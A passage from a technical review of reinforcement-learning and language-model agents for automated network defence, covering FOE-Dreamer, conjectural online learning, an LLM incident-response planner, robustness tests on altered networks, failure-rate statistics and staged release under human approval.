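The reduced versions of FOE-Dreamer show roughly how much each part contributed to its lead over Rainbow. Against the Avoidant attacker, FOE-Dreamer led by 54 points, of which the plain world model accounts for 24, the attacker model for 16 and the separate user variables for 14. Against the Enticed attacker, it led by 38 points, and the same parts account for 18, 10 and 10. These shares are rough because the gain from each part is about as large as the variation between seeds. Du and Kiekintveld also didn't test the user variables without the attacker model, so the effects of these two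 parts may depend on each other.

The attacker model learned from correct answers that Rainbow and IQN never received, so the fairest comparison is with the version that has neither addition. That version still beat Rainbow, but by less than half as much.

Du and Kiekintveld report four recurring failures. Against the Enticed attacker, the agent sometimes used both decoys within the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to a second machine. Against the Avoidant attacker, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a machine before it had identified which attacker it faced, which interrupted users for no benefit. When user activity rose suddenly mid-episode, the model briefly failed to separate the effects of users from those of the defender. The fourth failure affects any defender on this network, because an intruder who rewrites a scheduled script raises no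 alert until the script next runs.

The paper doesn't report how often these failures occurred or how many healthy machines the agent isolated. The score combines the attacker's progress with the disruption to users, so a network owner can't tell how much of the 48-point loss the defender itself caused.

Training on running machines taught the agent to account for how long actions take, which the turn-based simulators leave out. Isolating a machine took less than a second, while rebooting it took two to six seconds, sometimes longer than the gap between decisions. The agent learned to prefer isolation when the two actions were otherwise equally good.

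### How few interactions is that?

Three days are 259,200 seconds, enough for 51,840 decisions on each copy of the network, so the eight copies could collect at most about 415,000 real steps, or 4,150 episodes. Restoring the machines after each episode took 35 to 90 seconds, which lowers the maximum to between 350,000 and 390,000 steps. Time spent training the model would reduce it further.

FOE-Dreamer's 415,000 training steps are fewer than the millions that Du and Kiekintveld expect model-free methods to need, but more than the 300,000 that Martinez and colleagues used to train PPO agents for Challenge 2. The tasks differ too much to say which method learns faster, but the comparison makes it hard to call 415,000 steps a small number in absolute terms. One network would have to run for 24 days without a break to supply them, with a new attack starting every eight minutes.

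FOE-Dreamer, Rainbow and IQN all trained for three days, so the results show that FOE-Dreamer learned more in that time. They don't show how much less experience it would have needed to match the other two. Du and Kiekintveld plot the losses by training day but don't report how many real steps each method took to reach a given score, which is needed to measure sample efficiency.

The number of policy updates may matter more to a network owner than the number of steps. FOE-Dreamer collects one episode from each of its eight copies of the network before it learns anything, so the untrained policy takes 800 real steps. Including resets, three days allow at most about 480 such rounds. An agent on a production network would have only that network to learn from, so if it still waited for eight episodes before each update, it would follow every bad policy for more than an hour.

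### What training on a production network would add

Du and Kiekintveld call their test network operational because it runs real software, but they state that it has no real users or attackers. They leave the transfer of a trained policy to a production network for future work, and warn that training there may need a different amount of experience.

After every episode, the researchers restored all eight machines from saved copies, so the effects of a mistake could last no longer than eight minutes. On a production network, restoring a machine would erase the work its users had done since the last copy.

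The attacker's actions would also be missing. In the test network, the researchers' script carried out the attack and could record every move, but a real intruder would not provide such a record. The agent could first train its attacker model in an emulated copy of the network, but the model would then depend on how closely the attacks in the copy resembled real ones.

Both attackers follow fixed scripts and appear in training as well as testing, so Du and Kiekintveld haven't shown that the agent can handle a new kind of attacker. They also exclude attacks on the learning process.

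FOE-Dreamer doesn't forbid the agent from trying unsafe actions. The reward penalises dropped sessions, but the agent may still isolate any machine at any time to learn. Rehearsal in the world model can only steer it away from harm that the model already predicts. A shield could block the worst actions during both rehearsal and data collection, but Du and Kiekintveld didn't test one.

### Updating a model while the defender works

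An agent needs far less experience if it starts with a model of the network and has to learn only a few unknown numbers. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind called conjectural online learning (COL). The defender starts with a list of possible values for the unknown numbers, called conjectures. After each observation, it updates the probability of each conjecture and uses these probabilities to plan its next action.

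The motivating example is the NotPetya attack of 2017. Researchers first took the malware for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. But the malware was built to destroy data, and the mistake delayed an effective response. A defender that can revise its assumptions during an attack could recover from such a mistake sooner.

As with the intrusion estimate in Hammar and Stadler's simulator, a conjecture becomes more probable if it predicted the latest observation better than the others did.

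One experiment shows why this matters. It ran on an emulated network with a defender that could block the address behind an alert. Halfway through, the researchers changed how often clients and the attacker set off alerts:

| Alert priority | Client, before | Attacker, before | Client, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
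| High | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Before the change, a medium alert was three times as likely to come from the attacker as from a client. Afterwards, the ratio was reversed, so a defender that kept its old assumptions would start blocking clients instead of the attacker.

Suppose the defender considers both columns of the table equally likely to apply, and half the traffic comes from the attacker. A high alert then has a probability of 17.5% under the old conditions and 55% under the new ones. Without taking any exploratory actions, the defender can raise its estimate of the probability that the new conditions apply from 50% to 76% after one high alert, and to 91% after a second.

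To choose an action, COL looks ℓ steps ahead. It searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost over those steps, adds an estimate of the cost after them, and carries out the first action. It then observes the result and plans again. Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the model predicts those ℓ steps correctly, the gap between the new policy's cost and the best possible cost is at most

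2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

times the gap for the policy it started from. With γ at 0.9, this factor is 18 for one step of lookahead and doesn't fall below 1 until the defender looks 29 steps ahead. The computing time grows exponentially with ℓ, so the guarantee may be of little use at the lookahead a defender can afford. A longer lookahead also helps only if the model is right, since a wrong model has more steps in which to go wrong.

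Most of the experiments ran in simulation, using alert statistics from about 100,000 measurements on an emulated network of 64 servers. The defender either waits or recovers all the servers at once, which cleans them but interrupts their users. When the defender had two conjectures about how far ahead the attacker plans, its probabilities settled on the right one after 5 steps. With two conjectures about the number of clients, this took 18 steps. The probabilities never settled when the number of clients kept changing. The defender's costs rose as its conjecture moved further from the truth.

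These step counts are small because the defender had little left to learn. Learning takes longer when there are more possibilities: COL needed about 7 minutes of computing to settle on one of two conjectures about the attacker, and 137 minutes to settle on one of eight. For comparison, CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes. PPO took about 9 minutes, but against an attacker with a fixed strategy. Hammar and colleagues warn that the methods solve different problems, so their times aren't directly comparable.

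On the emulated network, the researchers compared COL with two settings of Snort, the intrusion detection program, one that blocked traffic raising high-priority alerts and one that blocked traffic raising medium-priority alerts. COL was among the best at both stopping the attacker and sparing clients, while each Snort setting did well on only one. But the list of conjectures contained exactly the two sets of alert rates that the researchers used, an advantage no real defender would have.

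A list of conjectures can be useful even if it lacks the right one. In another test, attacks always succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates of up to 80%. The probabilities moved to the conjectures that best fitted the observations, as the theory predicts. According to Li, Hammar and colleagues (2024) in *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games*, even a complete list doesn't guarantee that the defender will find the right conjecture. The attacker acts on information that the defender doesn't have, so a wrong strategy may explain the defender's observations better than the true one.

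COL doesn't remove risky trials either. At each step, it picks a conjecture at random according to the current probabilities and acts as if it were true. Every action is therefore sensible under some model the defender considers possible, which rules out the pointless rebuilds of an epsilon-greedy agent. But if the defender considers isolating the old controller from the earlier example equally likely to be helpful or ruinous, COL would pick the helpful conjecture half the time, so it would probably isolate the controller within a step or two. A cautious planner would weigh the damage under both conjectures before acting.

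### Rehearsing with a language model

In 2025, Hammar and colleagues presented an incident-response planner that needs no trials on the network because it uses a language model for both planning and prediction. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-14B, which is small enough to run on ordinary hardware, on 68,000 examples of incidents with suitable responses. During an incident, a program gives the model current information about any vulnerabilities named in the logs.

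The planner tracks six stages of recovery: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring services. At each step, the language model proposes three actions. It simulates three complete recoveries for each one, predicting which stages are finished after every action. The planner then picks the action with the shortest average recovery.

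In one ransomware case, the reference response is to disconnect the infected server and check whether other machines are contacting the attacker. The next steps are to copy the disk before wiping it, replace the outdated operating system and restore the data from a backup.

The tests used logs from 25 published incidents and five false alarms. The planner needed 13.5 actions on average, counting any action with unnecessary steps as two. Google's Gemini 2.5 needed 16.2, DeepSeek-R1 17.1 and OpenAI's o3 17.3. Without the simulated recoveries, the small model needed 20.9, and the share of failed recoveries rose from 3.0% to 7.8%. Removing the extra training instead raised the average to 25.7 actions, and removing the vulnerability information raised it only to 14.7.

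Rehearsal made a large difference, even with just three simulated recoveries per action. Without it, the small model did worse than all three larger ones. The published comparison doesn't show that the small model is the better planner, because it doesn't include the larger models with the same kind of rehearsal, and newer models have since replaced them.

In two simulated incidents, one from Challenge 2 without its decoys, the planner recovered about as quickly as PPO, but PPO first needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident. That training is harmless in a simulator, but it requires a simulator already built for that incident.

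The planner's main risk is that the language model predicts the results of its own suggestions. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will avoid useless actions if at least one candidate is useful, it runs enough simulations, and

δ > 2 η Jmax (J̃max + 1)

where δ is the smallest number of actions that a useful action saves. If recoveries take up to 13 actions and δ is 1, η must be below 1/364. The model could then put no more than about 0.14% of its probability on the wrong outcomes, which is a lot to ask. In their tests, useless actions became rarer as the number of candidates increased, but much more slowly than the theory predicts. They take this as a sign that the conditions don't fully hold.

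The guarantee also covers only actions that achieve nothing. An action that makes things worse, such as wiping the only copy of the evidence, doesn't count as useless under the guarantee's definition, and the analysis leaves it out. The planner minimises the number of actions but doesn't account for how many people each one disrupts. Hammar and colleagues recommend that a person check most of the planner's actions before anyone carries them out.

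### Learning from earlier attackers

One intruder seldom stays long enough to teach a defender much. Experience with earlier intruders can help, provided that the new one behaves similarly. In the simplest approach, the defender treats the old results as if they were early trials against the new intruder:

estimate = (n₀ m₀ + n m) / (n₀ + n)

Here m₀ is the average return of an action over n₀ earlier trials, and m is its average over n trials against the new intruder. In an invented example, a decoy has returned −2 on average but returns −10 against the new intruder. If the defender counts 20 earlier trials, its estimate after five new trials is still −3.6. If it counts only two earlier trials, the estimate is −7.7. A large n₀ saves many trials if the new intruder is like the earlier ones, but otherwise the defender takes longer to correct its estimate. Someone has to choose n₀ before knowing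 whether the intruders are alike.

The defender can instead keep separate experience for each kind of attacker and work out which kind it faces. FOE-Dreamer's attacker variables do this implicitly, and they helped most against the Avoidant attacker, whose withdrawals are hard to interpret. Huang and Zhu do it explicitly, by updating the probability that a user is an attacker after each action. In one scenario from their case study of a chemical plant, the defender's payoff was $55,570 lower when an attacker passed for a legitimate user than when the defender knew the user's identity. The loss fell to $35,570 when the defender also disguised how well protected its system was.

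The evidence for transfer to unfamiliar attackers is much weaker. FOE-Dreamer was trained and tested against the same two attacker scripts, COL had a list of possible attackers, and the language model's 25 test incidents came from published data sets. An intruder could also exploit a defender's reliance on past experience. If the intruder withdrew from the first decoys, they would look like the Avoidant attacker, and a defender that had learned to rely on decoys against such attackers might not isolate machines when the intruder returned.

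## Deciding when a trained agent may act

A training score is an average over the attackers and networks an agent practised on, so it can hide rare disasters and may not carry over to a different network. On the 37-machine emulated network described earlier, one agent moved straight from its simulator lost more points than a defender that did nothing. Before an operator lets an agent act on live machines, someone has to test it under conditions that training didn't cover and decide which actions it may take without approval.

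### What to measure

Besides the average score, an operator needs to know:

- how bad the worst episodes are, for instance the average over the worst 5% (the CVaR used earlier)
- how often the agent isolates or rebuilds healthy machines, in quiet periods as well as during attacks
- how long it takes from the first alert to a completed action
- how much the result changes when the same program trains again from a different random start
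- how the agent performs against attackers and on networks that were absent from its training

Choosing an action takes up very little of the response time. Wolk and colleagues measured 0.27 milliseconds per decision for a single PPO agent and 27.8 milliseconds for a vote among 37 models. Detecting the attack, getting approval and rebooting a machine all take far longer.

Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) recommend training at least five agents, and preferably 20 or 50, before making claims about a method. They trained 20 agents in MiniCAGE for each of four PPO settings. After 2.5 million steps, performance had levelled off with two of the settings, while agents trained with the other two were still improving and differed more from each other. These comparisons show how reliable the training method is, but an operator releases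 a single agent, which may be better or worse than average and therefore needs its own tests.

### Unfamiliar networks and attackers

In 2022, Wolk and colleagues tested the six defenders they had trained for Challenge 2 on three altered versions of the network, without retraining them. In the first, they swapped the identities of four user machines, which changed the machines' operating systems and the intruder's route. In the second, they swapped two enterprise servers. In the third, they left the machines unchanged but gave the intruder extra routes from user machines to servers.

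They also wrote a new attacker, RandomMeander. The original Meander script normally does not return to a machine it has already exploited. RandomMeander attacks any machine it knows about, so it wastes moves on machines it still holds but can also retake ones the defender has cleaned.

These are average scores over 100 steps for four of the defenders. The first four columns of scores are against B_line, and the last two are on the original network.

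| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vote among five groups of PPO agents | −11.5 | −54.5 | −56.3 | −19.4 | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| One agent, trained on a sequence of attackers | −19.8 | −50.6 | −38.7 | −29.8 | −18.2 | −24.7 |
| One agent, trained on a random mix of attackers | −17.0 | −27.3 | −54.1 | −16.7 | −22.8 | −37.5 |
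| One policy for the action, one for the target | −17.7 | −55.2 | −76.3 | −16.8 | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The group vote came second in the competition, but after the user machines changed places, it lost twice as many points as the agent trained on a random mix. Choosing a defender by its competition score would have been a mistake on that network. Each bit of the observation describes one machine, so the agents had learned behavior tied to individual machines. The decoys also depend on the operating system, so those the agents had learned to use no longer suited the swapped servers.

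RandomMeander is a weaker attacker than Meander, since a defender that did nothing lost 794 points to RandomMeander and 972 to Meander. Yet five of the six trained defenders did worse against RandomMeander than against Meander.

Wolk and colleagues think the swaps are unlikely in practice because organisations usually know what their servers run. They consider overlooked routes more realistic, and those hurt the agents' performance much less. Even the worst score in the table, −76.3, is far better than the −184 of the fixed rule that restores machines, whose score hardly changed on the altered networks. The agents were still useful, but much less so than their original scores suggested.

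McFadden and colleagues found larger drops in MiniCAGE. An agent trained only against B_line scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against Meander. An agent trained against both scored −40.2 against B_line and −79.2 against Meander. Over a mixture of the two attackers, the first agent scored −61.4 and the second −60.2, so varied training improved the worst result but barely improved the average.

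The order of moves mattered almost as much. Agents trained with the defender moving first scored −17.2 when tested in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first scored −15.8 in that order and −21.0 when the defender moved first. Testing in only one order could therefore be badly misleading.

### One agent for networks of different sizes

A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so adding a machine usually means training a new agent. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) presents TERLA (Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents), which is designed to avoid this. TERLA converts the alerts into a graph of machines and subnets, and a graph neural network condenses the graph into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. The agent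 then chooses one of five general actions, such as rebuilding the most compromised machine, and a fixed rule uses the alerts to pick the machine.

They trained each type of agent for about a million steps in Challenge 4 and tested it for 100 episodes of 500 steps:

| Defenders | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| No action | −6,650 | 1,420 |
| PPO with TERLA's reward and timing changes only | −6,300 | 940 |
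| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 |
| Plain PPO | −2,825 | 912 |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 | 917 |
| One TERLA agent copied to all five positions | −2,048 | 799 |

The shared agent lost 28% fewer points than plain PPO. TERLA agents also acted 6% to 7% of the time, compared with about a third for plain PPO. That probably means less disruption, although Restore was still their most common action, and healthy and compromised machines are combined in the counts.

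Dudman and Bull tested the shared agent on the same network segments it had trained on, so the result shows that one policy can defend segments of up to 16 and up to 48 machines, but not that it can defend an unfamiliar network. The agent also performs far below the best known level, since KEEP loses only about 191 points per episode in the same challenge.

### Common faults in published tests

McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to security. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 faults. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. These are the faults that matter most for judging readiness:

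| Fault | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doesn't show that training had converged | 42.4% | 28.8% |
| Omits training settings | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Doesn't examine variation between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% |
| Ignores that the agent can't see the full state | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Doesn't deal with changing attackers or networks | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| Doesn't separate what the agent learned from help built into the task | 22.7% | 27.3% |
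| Uses an oversimplified environment | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Makes assumptions that a real deployment can't meet | 15.2% | 13.6% |

Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous network defense, and the review excludes teams of agents, so these percentages don't measure how common the faults are among network-defense agents. An operator can still check any published score for the same faults.

Help built into a trained defender needs a separate test. In TERLA, a fixed rule finds the most compromised machine for the defender. Dudman and Bull showed that their reward and timing changes didn't explain the improvement, but their random defender chose from the ordinary actions, so it didn't test the rule. A defender that chose at random among TERLA's five targeted actions would show how much the rule achieves without learning.

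### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose an operator will accept a serious failure, such as shutting down a healthy critical server, in at most 1 episode in 1,000. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. At 500 seconds each, that is 17 days on one copy of the network. With the two-hour tests and half-hour waits that Nyberg and colleagues used, it would take ten months. If one failure occurs, the operator needs about 4,700 episodes in total to support the same bound.

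The bound applies only to the attackers and conditions in the test. It also requires independent episodes, and 3,000 repeats of a script that nearly always takes the same route may contain much less information than 3,000 independent episodes.

Quiet periods need a separate test, because a defender can shut down a healthy server when nobody is attacking. If the limit is one such shutdown a year, the same calculation requires about three years of running without one, or one year on three independent copies of the network.

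An intruder can make a rare failure common. If the defender fails in one unusual situation, an intruder who discovers it can recreate it at will. Frazer-Nash (2024), a British engineering consultancy, measures this risk as exploitability:

exploitability = attacker's score with the best attack found − attacker's score with its current attack

Researchers look for the best attack by training an attacker to beat the finished defender. Frazer-Nash reports that exploitability fell from 39.5 to −12.5 for a Challenge 2 defender, and it counts any value of zero or below as success.

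True exploitability can't be below zero, because a perfect attacker could always keep its current attack. A value of −12.5 means that the search found only an attack worse than the existing one, and a better search might still find a weakness.

### Trials on real equipment

Tests outside simulators still run for far fewer than 3,000 episodes. Oesch, Austria and colleagues wrote in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) that nobody was using these agents in practice. They describe CASTLE, a US defence research programme that requires its contractors to show that their agents work on an actual network. The contractors planned to use part of an existing network.

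The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme has tested agents on physical equipment as well as in simulation. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), researchers installed a "cyber first aid" agent on one of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's drone systems, and initial field trials showed that the agent's responses worked with the drone's equipment. Researchers had earlier tried this type of agent on a test rig with sensors, a robot and ordinary computers, where it blocked connections from attacking machines.

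Another group was working with the laboratory to install a team of learning agents on a stand-in for a Royal Navy platform management system, which controls equipment on a ship. Frazer-Nash believes this is a world first for automated defence of military control systems. Independent evaluators in the programme had also tested several agents, and the consultancy Accenture was due to test one of them against human attackers.

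These trials show that a learned policy can receive real alerts and control real equipment, which is an advance on simulation. But successful integration doesn't show how often the policy fails, and a programme's own newsletter is more likely to highlight what went well.

### Releasing an agent in stages

An operator can limit the damage from an untested weakness by expanding the agent's authority gradually:

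1. The agent recommends actions while analysts handle incidents as usual.
2. The agent prepares an action, and an analyst approves or rejects it.
3. The agent carries out reversible actions itself, such as isolating an ordinary workstation, and asks about the rest.
4. The agent also carries out some actions that are hard to reverse, with a shield still blocking the worst ones.

Dudman and Bull propose the first stage for TERLA, on an emulated network with a real detection system. At this stage, analysts can count needless recommendations without anyone losing service. But they can't see what would have happened had they acted on the recommendations they didn't follow, so good recommendations in the first stage don't guarantee good results in the third.

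An agent's authority should depend on the machine as well as the action. Isolating a workstation may interrupt one person, but isolating an authentication server can lock out a company. An agent could therefore have third-stage authority over workstations while still needing approval to act on any server.

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a system with permissions of this kind. It gathers information automatically. It can carry out reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a language model has checked the evidence. Disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of the network requires a person's approval. (Elsewhere in the paper, every configuration change requires approval, so the rule for reversible steps isn't entirely clear.)

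In the design that Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested, each proposed action comes with a rollback script, a set of commands to undo it. The design also includes a trial run on a digital copy of the network and a kill switch that returns the system to rule-based monitoring in under a minute. The tests covered data loading, alert speed, detection accuracy and response time, but they don't show whether rollback works during an attack.

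Rolling back a command may not undo its consequences. If an intrusion was real, reconnecting the workstation also lets the intruder back in, and operators can roll back a Restore only if they have a copy of the disk.

The operator also needs a fallback policy for when the agent is switched off or unsure. In SENTINEL-RL, a person takes over when the policy spreads its probabilities too evenly across actions. This catches uncertainty but misses mistakes made by a confident agent, such as one that gives 99.96% of its probability to one action. The fallback also needs testing, because a fixed rule was much better than inaction in Challenge 2 but worse than inaction on the emulated network of Nyberg and colleagues.

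### Approval takes time

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median cycle time of 6.3 seconds, measured up to the point when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. They describe the cycle as running from detection to human approval, but the figure excludes the time the analyst takes to decide. The alert takes 2.3 seconds and a language model's written explanation takes 3.8, while the policy's selection of an action takes only 0.04.

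CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes, which gives an analyst at the screen plenty of time to read the explanation and decide. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, which would leave the analyst fewer than 21 seconds. An analyst who is asleep or busy with another incident might not respond in time even to an average intruder.

A simple comparison helps decide which actions should wait. Let q be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, C the harm from carrying out a wrong one, and D the extra harm from delaying a right one. If the analyst would catch every mistake, automatic action is better when

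(1 − q) D > q C

On recorded network data, 91% of the events that SENTINEL-RL flagged as attacks were real attacks. If 9% of its recommended actions were also wrong, acting automatically would be better than waiting for an analyst whenever the delay did more than about a tenth of the harm of a needless action. Isolating a workstation could easily meet this threshold, since a needless isolation interrupts one person for a few minutes and a delay could let the intruder spread. Shutting down a factory's operational server probably wouldn't meet it. Analysts also approve some mistaken actions, so waiting for them is less valuable than this calculation implies.

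As a compromise when nobody answers, the system could wait briefly, then isolate the workstation for ten minutes and call an analyst. It would then reconnect the workstation unless the analyst extended the isolation. This would delay an intruder, and a false alarm would cause only a short outage.

### Retraining after release

Oesch and colleagues find it hard to see how current algorithms could adapt to changing networks and attackers without continuous retraining, either on the actual network or in a shadow environment that imitates it.

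Retraining an agent on the actual network brings back exploration, as fine-tuning does, so an agent that had stopped shutting down healthy servers could shut them down again while exploring. Approval rules and shields would still apply, but they also limit what the agent can learn. A shadow environment keeps these trials away from users, but the agent must then be transferred again from an imitation to the real network.

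Each update also produces a new policy, so the 3,000 clean episodes of the old one are not direct evidence that the new one is safe. If testing takes 17 days and the agent retrains every week, the operator needs three test networks running in parallel to test every new policy.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues require each new version to detect a minimum share of known attacks in held-out data before release. This test can catch an agent that no longer detects an old attack, but it doesn't measure needless shutdowns or cover new attackers. Their design also lets a new version run alongside the active one without controlling anything. An agent that makes a decision every five seconds makes 17,280 a day. If the two versions disagree on 1% of them, analysts have about 170 cases a day to review before they decide which version should be active.
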